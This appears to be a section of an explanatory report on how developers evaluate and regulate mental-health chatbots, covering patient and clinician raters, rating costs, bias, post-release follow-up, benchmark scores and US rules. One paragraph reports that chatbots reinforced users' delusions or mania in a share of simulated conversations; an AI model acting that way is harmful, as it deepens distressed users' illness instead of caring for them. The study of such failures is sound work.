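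A developer shouldn't average clinicians' scores with those from people with lived experience. In a hypothetical case, ten clinicians approve a reply because it asks about suicide and gives a crisis line, while six of ten people who have been suicidal say they would have stopped talking. The average would be mildly positive. If the scores were kept separate, the developer could see that the reply contains the right steps but needs different wording, and both groups could then test a new version.

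Some projects involve patients in other ways. Dwyer and colleagues built MindBench.ai with the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American organisation of people with mental illness and their families, and sought comments from a patient advisory board. MindBench.ai's chatbot profiles cover what companies do with people's conversations, which matters to users but which raters can't see from a transcript. OpenAI's MentalHealthBench announcement has a section on users' perspectives, separate from the one on its work with experts. Asking users what they value is a good start, but it gives them less influence than letting them write criteria or score replies.

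### Cost, scarcity and professional bias

K-Bench shows how much work detailed clinical rating takes. For each conversation they rated, clinicians completed a form requiring 107 answers, and they completed 478 forms in total. The public comparison of 125 configurations involves 25,000 conversations. Having three clinicians rate each conversation would take 75,000 forms, about 157 times as many.

Mental-health care is short of staff, so time clinicians spend rating conversations may be time away from patients. This is a good reason to have them write scenarios and criteria, which developers can reuse, and to save their ratings for difficult or dangerous conversations. It is a weaker reason to leave them out, because a company that can afford to offer emotional support to millions of people can probably afford a few hundred hours of clinicians' time.

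Clinicians may also be biased. A therapist might dislike the idea of a chatbot doing therapy, or compare it with the care a good therapist provides in person. The patient who spoke to Parks and colleagues said the alternative was to receive nothing. A reply can be worse than a therapist's and still be better than no reply, so the instructions should specify which comparison raters are making. Blinding helps with dislike of chatbots, but raters would still need that instruction.

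Money can bias clinicians in the other direction if the chatbot's developer pays them. Parks and colleagues, who make the case for involving patients, also have an interest because they work for Unmind, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Nova. An evaluator can reduce the risk of bias by publishing the criteria before collecting ratings, paying raters the same whatever they conclude, and letting them publish objections.

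### Keep testing after release

However well a chatbot does on these four tests, a developer can only learn whether people get better by following users over time. Before release, it could run a small supervised trial. After release, it could ask consenting users about their symptoms, their contact with other people and whether they sought help, at the start and after one, three and six months. Those who stop replying need particular attention, since they may have recovered or become too unwell to answer. Without a comparison group, the developer can't tell how much the chatbot contributed to any change.

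The transcript tests also need repeating, because a newer model isn't always better. On HealthBench-Psych, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.591 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.620, while Kimi K3 scored 0.568 and its predecessor, Kimi K2.6, scored 0.627. Both differences were larger than chance would readily explain. But Transluce found that the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in 2–36% of its simulated conversations, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Both results can be true because a model can become less likely to encourage a delusion while getting worse at answering questions about medication.

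Waiting too long can make a test impossible. The companies had withdrawn those older models, so Transluce could no longer examine them in the apps where most people had used them. Anyone investigating a past harm would need test results from that time or a preserved copy of the whole product.

### What laws and regulators ask

In many countries, a product that claims to treat depression or anxiety counts as a medical device and needs evidence of safety and effectiveness. Most digital products that make such claims never go through regulatory review, according to Parks and colleagues. Dwyer and colleagues describe how companies commonly avoid this review by offering "therapy" while stating in the small print that they don't provide clinical services. Earlier makers of mental-health apps did something similar by calling their products wellness tools.

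Utah's House Bill 452, which took effect in May 2025, offers a legal defence to mental-health chatbot companies that have filed and followed a written policy meeting certain conditions. To qualify, a company must, among other things, involve licensed mental-health professionals in developing and reviewing the chatbot, and test it before release and regularly afterwards. The act doesn't require every developer to employ clinicians. These are the 2025 terms, which may since have been amended.

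The act leaves open how many clinicians a company needs and what they must do. One therapist who reads a few transcripts might count as taking part in the review. The testing standard is much more demanding, because the chatbot's replies must pose no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. Clinicians can identify dangerous replies, but to show that the risk is no greater, a company would have to compare what happens to the chatbot's users with what happens to therapists' patients.

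The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, put similar questions to its Digital Health Advisory Committee on 6 November 2025. The committee discussed what evidence generative-AI devices for mental health should have before they go on sale, and how to monitor them afterwards. Its advice doesn't bind the agency. The FDA's authority depends largely on what a product is intended to do. A general chatbot that people use for emotional support may therefore fall outside the device rules, even if it has far more distressed users than any app that claims to treat them.
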